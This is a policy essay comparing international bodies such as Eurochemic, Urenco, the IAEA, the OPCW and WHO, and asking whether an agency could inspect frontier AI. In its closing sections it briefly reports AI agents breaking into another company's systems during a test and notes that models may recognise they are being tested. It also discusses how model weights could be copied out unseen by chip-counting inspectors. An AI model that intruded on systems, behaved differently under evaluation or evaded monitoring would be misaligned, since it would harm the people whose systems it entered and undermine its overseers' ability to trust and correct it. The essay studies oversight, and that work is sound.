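European governments have also built dangerous plants jointly. Eurochemic, a company that grew to 13 member countries, ran a reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium from 1966 to 1974. Its multinational staff separated more than 600 kg of plutonium, at least 75 significant quantities, with no known diversion. The plant closed because it lost money. France and Britain could undercut it with larger plants of their own, and Germany made its commercial plans with them.

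Urenco has lasted much longer. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and the company now enriches uranium in all three countries and in the United States. The British and Dutch governments and two German utilities own it. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on security and on who may receive the technology. Customers that buy its centrifuges receive sealed machines and don't see the design.

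CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the clearest example of an international body running its own facilities. It owns its accelerators, employs its own staff and has a council in which each member state has one vote. It also has the least to fear from spies, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

Intelsat began in 1964 as a jointly owned system of communications satellites. The satellites were strategically important, though not dangerous, and the United States had a long lead in building them. It shared them on terms that favored itself. An American company managed the system in the early years and held about 60% of it, and votes depended on how much each member invested. Other countries accepted this because they got telephone and television links they could not have built alone. They later negotiated the American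 share down. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival. Intelsat worked well for decades before its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

| | Legal owner | Physical guard | Operator | Who decides | Danger of what is held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (1946 plan) | The Authority | At most a token UN force | The Authority | The Authority, answerable to a UN organ | Extreme | Never created |
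| IAEA fuel reserve | IAEA | Kazakhstan | Ulba plant | Director General, under the Board's criteria | Low without an enrichment plant | Full since 2019, no known release |
| Smallpox virus | United States and Russia, in practice | The same | CDC and VECTOR | WHO committee on research; the two holders on destruction, in practice | Extreme | No known escape from either store |
| WHO BioHub | Switzerland owns the laboratory; contracts cover the samples | Switzerland | Spiez Laboratory | WHO and the providers, by contract | Moderate | Small and voluntary |
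| Euratom | The Community | Member states and companies | Companies | The user, within Euratom's rules | High | Title on paper since 1958 |
| Eurochemic | Joint company of 13 countries | Belgium | The company | Its shareholders and their governments | High | Closed as a loss-maker in 1974 |
| Urenco | Two governments and two utilities | Host countries | The company | Three governments, unanimously, on security | High | Still running; leaked its designs |
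| CERN | CERN | CERN | CERN | Council, one vote per member | Low | Long success |
| Intelsat (to 2001) | Its members jointly | Little to guard | An American company, later its own staff | Votes weighted by investment | Low, but strategically valuable | Success, then privatised |

### Can a body with many members keep a secret?

On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The Russians had parked a rented car next door, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the agency's wireless network, but Russia called the visit routine. At the time the OPCW was dealing with the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and with the attack on Douma six days earlier. The four also planned to travel to Switzerland and had looked up the laboratory at Spiez, which tests samples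 for the OPCW and now houses the BioHub.

Russia was a member of the OPCW, with diplomats who could attend its meetings and read much of its paperwork, so the team was presumably after what members don't get to see. The OPCW didn't catch them. Dutch counter-intelligence did, with British help, and the Dutch government expelled them. An international body has no police or spy-catchers of its own, which makes its secrets about as safe as its host country can make them, and less safe than that if the host is the one listening. (American intelligence had listened to the calls of the IAEA's head in Vienna.)

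The most damaging known leak from a multinational project was by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in 1972. Two years later he spent 16 days in a sensitive part of the enrichment plant at Almelo, translating German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of designs and the names of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran, whose first centrifuges at Natanz were descended from the machines he had read about at Almelo.

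Urenco's being multinational was only partly to blame. The Manhattan Project was run by one government and guarded by an army, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Poor Dutch vetting and slow Dutch police work would have been a problem in a purely Dutch company too. But sharing did add to the risk. Khan's translation job existed because two countries were pooling designs in two languages, and carelessness by a contractor in any of the three countries could expose the secrets they shared.

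An agency open to every state would have a worse problem than Urenco did, because its staff would come from the governments most eager to have the secret, and it could not easily check their backgrounds without asking those governments.

### Who has the guards?

In these cases governments have let international bodies own dangerous things, write rules for them and inspect them, but have kept control of the guards. Only CERN has full control of its site, and it has nothing that states would go to war over. Leaving security to the host state has some advantages, because the state has police, courts and soldiers, and it is clear who is responsible for an accident. But the international owner can hold the material only as long as the host agrees.

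There was one exception, in Iraq. In April 1991 the Security Council put Iraq's bomb-usable nuclear material under the "exclusive control" of the IAEA, for custody and removal, and by early 1994 the agency had shipped Iraq's highly enriched uranium to Russia. The agency did the job well, but Iraq had just lost a war, the quantity was small, and the task was to transfer the uranium to another state.

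Eurochemic disproves the claim that only a single state can operate something so dangerous. The company ran the plant itself, and its staff, who came from many countries, handled plutonium every day for eight years. Belgium provided the law and the police, which fits the pattern, but no Belgian government tried to seize the plutonium, so the host's physical power over the plant turned out not to matter.

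It would have mattered more if the members had been enemies or had depended on the plant. The 13 members were Turkey and a dozen Western European countries, all on fairly good terms, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union belonged. Nobody had to give anything up to join. France continued throughout to separate plutonium for its own bombs at Marcoule, a site the 1946 plan would have required it to hand over.

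## Do the failures come from design or from great-power obstruction?

Eurochemic had workable rules and members on good terms, so its success can't show which of the two mattered more. The failures of the IAEA, WHO, the OPCW and the IPCC raise the same question, which matters to anyone founding a new agency because founders can write better rules but can't choose how China, Russia or the United States will behave.

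### Three explanations

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), look for causes inside the agencies. An agency gets much of its authority from applying general rules impersonally, but this habit can make staff slow to notice what is happening around them and more attached to the rules than to what the rules are for. Barnett and Finnemore call behaviour that undermines an organisation's stated goals "dysfunction", and dysfunction that comes from the bureaucracy's own culture "pathology". They also reject the idea that governments close agencies that perform badly, since many of these agencies survive for years.

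Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states, and that these states ignore institutions when it suits them. Keohane and Martin (1995) quote his claim that "institutions have minimal influence on state behavior". They reply that he had earlier expected the European Community to weaken after the Cold War, but that both it and NATO were taking in new members. They also object that his general claim is harder to disprove than his forecasts were.

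Other scholars put more weight on design. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued in 2001 that governments choose an institution's membership, voting rules and powers deliberately, to solve particular problems. Related research on delegation covers how much freedom governments should give staff who may have aims of their own. These scholars would look for the cause of an agency's failure in a mandate that is too narrow, a voting rule that lets one state block everything, or staff who have too much or too little freedom.

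These explanations make different predictions. If Mearsheimer is right, results should change when the interests of powerful states change, and new rules should make little difference. If design matters most, new rules should change results even when the same governments object. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, there should be errors that no government wanted and no rule required.

### Lall's comparison of 53 organisations

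In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political economist Ranjit Lall tried to measure some of this across 53 international organisations. Lall used ratings by the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and combined each government's scores into one measure of performance. The British and Australian ratings covered six matters, including results, cost control and transparency. The five governments agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.49 between one government's ratings and the others'.

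He then scored each organisation's autonomy from its member states, adding up six items that each run from 0 to 1:

- whether the staff propose new policies
- whether they draft the budget
- whether they set the governing organ's agenda
- whether that organ decides by majority (1), by a larger majority (0.5) or unanimously (0)
- the share of contributions that comes from donors other than states
- the share of income that the organisation earns for itself

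Lall calculated this score twice, once for formal autonomy, using the treaties and rule books, and once for actual autonomy, using a survey of officials at all 53 organisations and a check of the accounts. Actual autonomy was associated with better performance in five of his six statistical models, and the exception used Danish ratings of only 17 organisations. Formal autonomy had no statistically significant association with performance in any of the six.

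Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, repeated the exercise with 54 institutions, ratings from 2008 to 2018 and a sixth evaluator. Across the six sets of ratings, performance had an average correlation of 0.54 with actual autonomy and −0.04 with formal autonomy. Actual autonomy alone therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in ratings (0.54 squared). The two kinds of autonomy had almost no correlation with each other (−0.05). In almost half of the institutions, at least one governing organ could decide by majority but in practice waited for consensus.

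The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), two UN agencies in Rome, have nearly the same members, and each had about 4,000 staff. Both have rules that give staff a leading role. But in practice, committees of government delegates propose the FAO's main policies, and it had the fifth-lowest rating of the 50 organisations that Britain and Australia assessed. WFP staff do write its plans and budgets, and it had the eighth-highest rating. During the Cold War, WFP officials pushed through food projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, its largest donor.

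Lall attributes the gap between rules and practice to a change in what governments want. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an inspection gives each of ten members 1 unit of reassurance but does 3 units of harm to the inspected state by exposing its secrets. When the members write the rules, none of them knows who will come under suspicion, and inspections look worthwhile because the total benefit of 10 exceeds the harm of 3. Once the inspectors arrive, the inspected state gains 1 and loses 3, so it now has a reason to break a rule that it was right to sign.

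This finding may not fully apply to the four agencies, because Lall's sample includes WHO but not the IAEA, the OPCW or the IPCC, and most of the organisations in it do aid and development work. Donors might also give more freedom to organisations that already perform well, so that success causes autonomy. Lall tested for this with a statistical technique and still found the link, but he advises caution about the result.

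Lall's findings are mixed for inspectorates. Organisations with highly technical work had more actual autonomy, which is encouraging for an agency like the IAEA that measures isotopes in single particles. But organisations that monitor states' compliance, about a quarter of the sample, tended to have less (a correlation of −0.35). He thinks governments can easily observe that kind of work. His autonomy score also omits the power that matters most to an inspector, the legal right to enter a building. His results therefore don't show that formal rules are unimportant, and we need to look at the cases to judge whether inspection rules matter.

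### When the rules stayed and cooperation changed

Syria's legal duties to the OPCW, including immediate access for inspectors, were the same before and after Assad fell in December 2024. Under Assad, OPCW staff settled seven of 26 open issues in about a decade. Within 14 months of returning under his successor, they found dozens of undeclared munitions. The OPCW's members didn't relax the test for restoring Syria's vote until November 2025, eight months after inspectors had returned, so that change can't have caused the cooperation.

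The comparison is strong evidence that Assad's refusal had held up the inspectors, but weaker evidence that great-power obstruction was the cause. Russia made refusal less risky by shielding Assad from penalties, but he might have hidden weapons even without a protector. Mearsheimer's argument needs amending, because a medium-sized power with a determined government can defeat inspectors on its own territory.

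Iran is a messier case. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, but Iran kept applying the deal's inspection rules until February 2021. It then cut inspectors' access and also dropped some of the rules, including an Additional Protocol it had never ratified. A comparison of inspections before and after 2018 therefore holds the design constant only until 2021. Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement stayed the same throughout. Under that agreement, inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day in early 2025, but by November 2026 they could enter only a single power station.

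The American exit was not obstruction in the strict sense either, because Trump was not trying to stop the inspections. A great power can wreck an inspection system as a side effect of pursuing something else, and no clause against obstruction would have covered that.

### When the rules changed and the opponents stayed

Nuclear inspection improved a good deal after the 1991 failure in Iraq. In 1992 inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within about two months. Later they found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, which led to the IAEA Board's finding against Iran in 2025. Neither government wanted inspectors to succeed, so goodwill doesn't explain the improvement.

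New law explains only part of the improvement. The Additional Protocol did not exist when inspectors took their samples in North Korea. The IAEA's long-neglected right to request special inspections had not changed on paper either, but it took on practical force when Blix invoked it in 1993, which fits Lall's distinction between formal and actual autonomy well. North Korea refused the request, and the improvement went no further.

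The change in who decides on attribution is the better experiment, because so little else changed at the time. In November 2017 Russia's veto ended the body that identified users of chemical weapons in Syria. Seven months later the OPCW's members gave the job to their own staff, by 82 votes to 24. Russia was still opposed and Assad was still uncooperative. But the Conference decides such matters by a two-thirds majority of those voting, so the opponents would have needed 36 of the 106 votes:

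106 ÷ 3 ≈ 35.3

They were 12 short. In April 2020 the OPCW's staff named Syria's air force as responsible for three attacks.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that rules merely reflect power. A defender of Mearsheimer could answer that it had very little consequence for Assad, and that a report without a penalty is the "minimal influence" Mearsheimer meant. That is fair as an account of Assad's behaviour, because Russia could still veto sanctions.

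### Mistakes that nobody imposed

Neither powerful states nor the rules that bind the agencies can explain some of the errors. The clearest example is WHO's denial that COVID-19 was airborne. No government stood to gain from it, and WHO was free to say otherwise. Barnett and Finnemore's account fits fairly well, since WHO's advisers kept applying an old rule about droplets after the evidence had turned against it, but a shortage of physicists among them may explain the error equally well. WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014 and the OPCW's handling of its dissenting inspectors are further examples, since WHO was free to act sooner and the OPCW was free to act more openly.

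Lall attributes WHO's poor response to COVID-19 largely to its lack of independence from powerful members and of authority over them. That seems to explain the data China withheld, but not WHO's mistake about airborne transmission. Still, he found that organisations under tighter government control did worse on average, which counts against the obvious remedy for bureaucratic error, closer government supervision of staff. Barnett and Finnemore's theory also can't easily predict when a bureaucratic pathology will occur. WHO, for example, was slow to raise the alarm over Ebola in 2014 but quick to do so in 2026.

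### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the main failures by what went wrong. In a detection failure, staff did not know that something was happening. In an access failure, they knew what they needed to examine, but a government stopped them. In a judgement failure, the conclusion was wrong, late or distorted even though better evidence was available. In an enforcement failure, governments ignored or overrode a sound finding or warning.

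| Failure | Type | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA misses Iraq's secret enrichment, before 1991 | Detection | Design: routine visits covered declared places only |
| IAEA misses North Korea's enrichment plant, before 2010 | Detection | Design, then expulsion: the 1994 deal limited inspectors to five facilities |
| WHO learns late of Ebola in Congo, 2026 | Detection | Probably armed conflict and weak local surveillance |
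| North Korea closes two suspected waste sites to the IAEA, 1993 | Access | The inspected state |
| IAEA loses track of Iran's centrifuges, then its uranium, from 2021 | Access | The inspected state, after the American exit and later the attacks |
| OPCW cannot find Syria's hidden weapons, 2014–24 | Access | The inspected state, under Russian protection |
| WHO cannot establish the origin of COVID-19 | Access | A great power: China |
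| UN investigators lose their mandates on Syria (2017) and North Korea (2024) | Access | A great power: Russia |
| WHO declares the Ebola emergency late, 2014 | Judgement | The secretariat |
| WHO declares the COVID-19 emergency late and overpraises China, 2020 | Judgement | The secretariat, while China withheld data |
| WHO denies airborne spread, 2020 | Judgement | The secretariat and its advisers |
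| OPCW gives no full public answer to the Douma dissent until 2023 | Judgement | The secretariat |
| IPCC summary loses four figures, 2014 | Judgement | Design: the text needed every government's consent |
| North Korea builds a bomb after the 1993 referral | Enforcement | Governments feared war, and China opposed sanctions |
| The United States invades Iraq despite the IAEA's finding, 2003 | Enforcement | A great power: the United States |
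| Syria goes on using chemical weapons after 2013 | Enforcement | The Syrian government, with Russia's veto |
| Most governments wait after WHO's COVID-19 alarm, February 2020 | Enforcement | Governments of all sizes |
| IAEA Board takes 15 months to report Iran, 2025–26 | Enforcement | The Board's majority |

Ten of the 18 rows are failures of access or enforcement, where better work by the staff would have changed little. But the totals are weak evidence, because the rows differ widely in importance and someone else could split or merge them. The IPCC row also fits awkwardly, because the scientific judgment was correct and governments then removed the result.

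WHO has three of the five judgement failures and the IAEA has none, probably because their work differs rather than the quality of their staff. IAEA staff can report that they were unable to verify something and stop there. WHO has to decide whether to issue a global warning before the evidence is in, and it will sometimes be wrong whichever way it decides.

### Are design and power the same cause?

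One could object that design and great-power obstruction are not separate causes. The Security Council's permanent members wrote their veto into the UN Charter, and no amendment can remove it unless all five ratify the change. The non-proliferation treaty exempts the same five states from compulsory inspection. If powerful states wrote the rules to suit themselves, then blaming the rules amounts to blaming those states. Choi's dissertation on how shifts in power affect security institutions does not separate design from obstruction either. Choi's explanation combines the number of great powers in an institution with how far its rules mainly restrain minor powers.

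The objection that great-power obstruction causes the failures is nearly right about enforcement, because an AI or chemical weapons treaty "without the veto" would require the states that hold the veto to agree to give it up.

Elsewhere it goes too far, because a rule that suited a great power when it signed can still bind it, or at least embarrass it, after its interests change. In the 1990s Russia joined a chemical weapons treaty that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and in 2018 it lost a vote under that treaty. Russia and China accepted the snapback clause in the 2015 Iran deal, and ten years later the sanctions returned over their protests.

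When governments revised the health regulations in 2005, small states were as keen as large ones to require consent, so that they could decide who entered their territory. Great powers have also helped inspectors gain access. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, and Assad gave up most of his chemicals in 2013, because the United States was threatening to attack. Without any great-power influence, the agencies would have avoided some of the worst interference but also lost some of their best access.

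Design and great-power obstruction therefore overlap almost completely as causes of failure to act on a finding, but much less as causes of failure to reach one. Voting rules, legal rights of entry and staff willing to use them have repeatedly let agencies reach conclusions that a permanent member of the UN Security Council disliked. They have led to penalties against a permanent member's will only where that member had agreed to the mechanism beforehand.

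### What the record leaves out

All of this evidence comes from cases that people noticed. If a government considers diverting plutonium but gives up the idea because it expects inspectors to catch it, there is nothing to investigate. Suppose that ten governments are tempted to cheat, inspection deters six of them, and the other four cause scandals. If only those four had been tempted and inspection had deterred nobody, the newspapers would report the same four scandals, so the number of scandals doesn't show how well inspection deters cheating.

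The cases where nothing went wrong don't settle the question either. About 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the IAEA's Board has found six in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their past work themselves. Six is a small number partly because most of the 180 never wanted a bomb. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with a treaty may show only that governments sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. This problem is severe for the Additional Protocol, because states with nothing to hide lose least by adopting it.

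It would help to know what governments intended, and there is some evidence of this. South Korea and Taiwan both had secret weapons projects in the 1970s. Inspection may have made these projects riskier, but pressure from a great power did most to stop them. The United States threatened the security ties on which both governments depended. Comparing one state with itself over time, as with Syria before and after Assad, also avoids the question of who chooses to join, but a revolution changes much more than a government's attitude to inspectors.

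The missing cases also include violations that nobody has discovered, which would count against the agencies. The world learned the extent of Iraq's programme because Iraq lost a war, and of Syria's remaining weapons because rebels took Damascus. If Assad had stayed in power, the OPCW's staff would still be reporting every month that his declaration had gaps, and his supporters would still be asking them for proof.

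## Could an international agency oversee frontier AI?

For years, the IAEA in Iraq and the OPCW in Syria checked declarations that omitted the most important facilities. An agency overseeing frontier AI would start with even less information. No government or company has to give any international body a list of its data centres, so inspectors would have to find them before they could check them.

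### What would the inspectors do?

Inspectors would start by locating large data centres and counting the chips in them. Companies would have to declare any big training run they planned, meaning the weeks or months of computation that produce a model's weights. Inspectors would then check whether the chips had done roughly the declared amount of work. They would also test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and report violations to whoever had the power to act.

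Counting chips is the task most like nuclear inspection, and the IAEA's sampling formula works for it unchanged. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips at a site, and inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing:

100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) ≈ 230

They would need to check only 230 chips, picked at random. A thousand is a sensible number to worry about. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 managed in practice, a thousand of them running for a year would do:

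1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Working out what the chips have done is much harder. A company with a million of them could do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. If inspectors could account for that to within 1%, the accuracy the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, the margin of error would still be 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a dozen models at the EU's threshold. Even 1% is optimistic, because a chip's useful speed varies a great deal with the software it runs.

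### Which nuclear tools have an AI counterpart?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI versions of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She asked how complex each tool would be to build, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether an AI agency should exist. The table below uses her feasibility ratings for the three tools she discusses at length. The other rows extend the comparison to methods that inspectors used in Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

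| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, trade and scientific sources | A public database of model releases, patents, leaks and chip shipments | Proposal; feasibility high |
| Voluntary reports beyond the legal duty | System cards (documents on abilities and risks that companies publish with a model), incident reports, audit results | System cards exist; feasibility of wider reporting medium |
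| Itemised inventory of nuclear material | A confidential list of the chips, servers and cooling equipment in a data centre | Proposal; feasibility low |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof chips, cryptographic signatures on data | Research proposals |
| Inspectors on site | Inspectors in data centres, evaluators inside companies | Evaluators at a few companies, by invitation |
| Satellite images | Pictures of the buildings and the heat they give off | Usable for large sites, but a poor guide to what the chips are doing |
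| Swipe samples | None known | Missing |
| Special inspection of an undeclared site | A right to enter an undeclared data centre | No international body has it |
| Yearly conclusion on each state | A yearly conclusion on each state or company | No international body issues one |

The database is the easiest to copy because nobody has to consent to it. The IAEA's version searches the web for keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle, adds new items twice a day and tags each with a country, a facility and a predicted relevance. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding items for the countries they follow. A research group could build something similar for AI without waiting for a treaty, but the hardware inventory needs an authority that can compel companies to submit one.

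Krawec rates tools by how easily someone could set them up, and the resulting order is almost the reverse of how much nuclear inspectors rely on them. Inspectors start from the inventory and use published material to check it. Still, an AI database might be more useful than the supporting role of published material at the IAEA suggests, because outsiders rather than inspectors exposed Natanz and Fordow. Planning permits, electricity contracts and shipping records could similarly expose a hidden data centre.

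She also recommends that an AI agency cross-check its sources as the IAEA does. For AI, there are plenty of company statements and news reports to compare, but very few independent measurements.

### The case for copying nuclear inspection

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the comparison is better than many people believe. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because "there is only one TSMC and one ASML", but nine nuclear powers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the chips' finest patterns. An agency with TSMC's delivery records could compare them with what data centres declared, much as the IAEA compares one country's recorded exports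 with another's imports.

His comparison slightly overstates his case, since it sets the number of chip suppliers against the number of bomb owners. The supply chain may also become less concentrated. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The longer the restrictions last, the more reason China has to make its own chips, which would not appear in TSMC's records.

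Brundage also argues that governments already agree on some things. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or to make biological weapons easy to build. Governments could therefore negotiate minimum safety and security standards and audit everyone with a very large amount of computing power. Each developer would then know that its rivals were meeting at least those standards, and would feel less pressure to cut corners.

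### The objections

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) object that AI leaves nothing to detect. A nuclear bomb requires special materials, and inspectors can find tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses, and anyone can download the open-source versions.

This objection is half right. A data centre with 100,000 chips is a very large building that draws more than 100 MW of electricity, so it is easier to find than a centrifuge hall. But the model inside it has no physical signature. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes:

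16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The copy would also fit on a portable drive, and inspectors counting chips the next day would find every one in place.

Brundage himself raises a related difficulty, which he calls the last mile problem. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but tracking the top hundred would be much harder, and the top thousand harder still. They might also never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up an effort to automate AI research. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, although nobody knows yet. If so, the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a diversion of plutonium would be far too slow, and only continuous monitoring would help.

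He suggests that AI systems could do some of this monitoring. That may be the only way to keep up, but the Chinese and American governments would each have good reason to distrust an AI auditor trained by a company from the other's country.

Rules based on computing power would also go out of date. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has been 8 kg since 1977, but the equivalent threshold for AI would have to fall as researchers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the requirement halved every year, after three years 125 chips could do what once took 1,000. Inspectors looking for a loss of that size among 100,000 chips would then have to check 1,826 of them instead of 230. The agency could manage that only if its members agreed to keep changing the threshold. WHO's members needed years to agree on each round of changes to the health regulations.

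Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends aviation as a better model, because the same international rulebook has governed the industry from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. The model suits ordinary AI products well but secret training runs badly, because other countries notice when an airline flies passengers abroad but may not notice a training run.

The objection that private companies own the systems seems weaker. Private companies also own many nuclear power stations and nearly all chemical plants, and governments that join the treaties require them to admit inspectors. AI is unusual in how much more the companies know than the governments that would have to regulate them.

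### Is there enough agreement about the danger?

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, concludes instead from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. He thought nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe. Afina and Lewis, who likewise saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk, preferred an agency modelled on the IPCC. The UN has since set up a scientific panel of roughly that kind.

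Both articles date from June 2023. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems during a test, so loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, though one break-in is not evidence of a threat to humanity. Stewart's point about consensus still holds, but nuclear history suggests that consensus isn't enough. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan after everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and the non-proliferation treaty came more than twenty years later. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect no comparable AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

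### What Brundage takes from Iran

Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, thinks an AI inspectorate would need access to facilities and credibility with nearly all governments, and that the IAEA largely had both. Almost nobody doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, but the war happened anyway. He therefore thinks an "IAEA for AI" may be necessary for some purposes but would not resolve a conflict in which one state refuses to follow the rules or the rules don't cover the problem. He also finds it plausible that the 2015 nuclear deal would have prevented the crisis had it survived, which suggests that inspectors are most useful when checking compliance with an agreement that both sides still want.

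He overstates the agreement a little, since Iran has long accused the agency of bias. But Iran did not seriously contest the count of its uranium before the war, and later events strengthened his argument. Having the facts did not prevent the attacks, and inspectors then lost the access they needed to gather more because of them.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, draws a similar conclusion from the cases of Iran and Syria, that inspectors supply reliable information and the great powers decide what happens next. He expects compliance with any AI agreement to rise and fall, but thinks one would still be worthwhile because even a temporary agreement could give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems.

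An AI agency would probably have weaker evidence than the IAEA's precise count of Iran's uranium. AI inspectors would more often have to report that they had found no dangerous behaviour in the time available, and that the model might have recognised it was being tested. A government that disliked such a report could dismiss it much more easily than a uranium count.

### Inspecting the United States and China first

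Nuclear inspection developed with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states exempt from compulsory checks. Other governments have always resented this exemption, but it helped make the system possible. The most powerful states gave up very little and had strong reasons to press everyone else to accept inspection, as the United States did with South Korea and Taiwan.

An AI agency could not do its job with the same exemption. According to the UN Panel, the United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If both stayed outside, inspectors would cover only the remaining 10%. They might learn nothing about the systems that led governments to create the agency, even if they counted every chip in France and Brazil correctly.

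The United States and China would have to want inspection for themselves. Each could gain valuable assurance about what the other is doing. But the United States leads five to one in computing power, and an agreement that froze computing power at today's levels would make that lead permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept such terms as fair. An agreement without a freeze would still require American companies to open their most valuable secrets to an international staff that included Chinese nationals. If the United States refused all the Chinese inspectors, as IAEA rules would allow, China would have little reason to trust the results.

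Great powers have occasionally accepted international inspectors. OPCW staff verified the destruction of Russia's declared chemical weapons, completed in 2017, and of the United States', completed in 2023. WHO teams visit the smallpox stores in both countries. In both cases, each government had already agreed what it would do with the dangerous material and could see that inspectors were checking the other country too. But when one power accuses another of a violation, an investigation may not follow. The United States determined in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Wasil, writing that November, notes that there was no official OPCW investigation at the time.

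Washington and Moscow relied on each other's inspectors, rather than an agency, to check their nuclear weapons. The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. A similar arrangement for AI between the United States and China seems more realistic than an agency with power over both, but the rest of the world would have to trust the two governments' account of the results.

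### Evaluators inside the companies

Neither government has accepted anything like this, but some American companies have started to admit outsiders voluntarily. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Altman then promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

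*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that external evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem began much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its own use of a model. An international agency that tested only released models would repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq of looking only where the government invited it.

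That same month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (signatories listed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and all six signatories are American, so it gives China no verifiable assurance and imposes no duty on Chinese developers.

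Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

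OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
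- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

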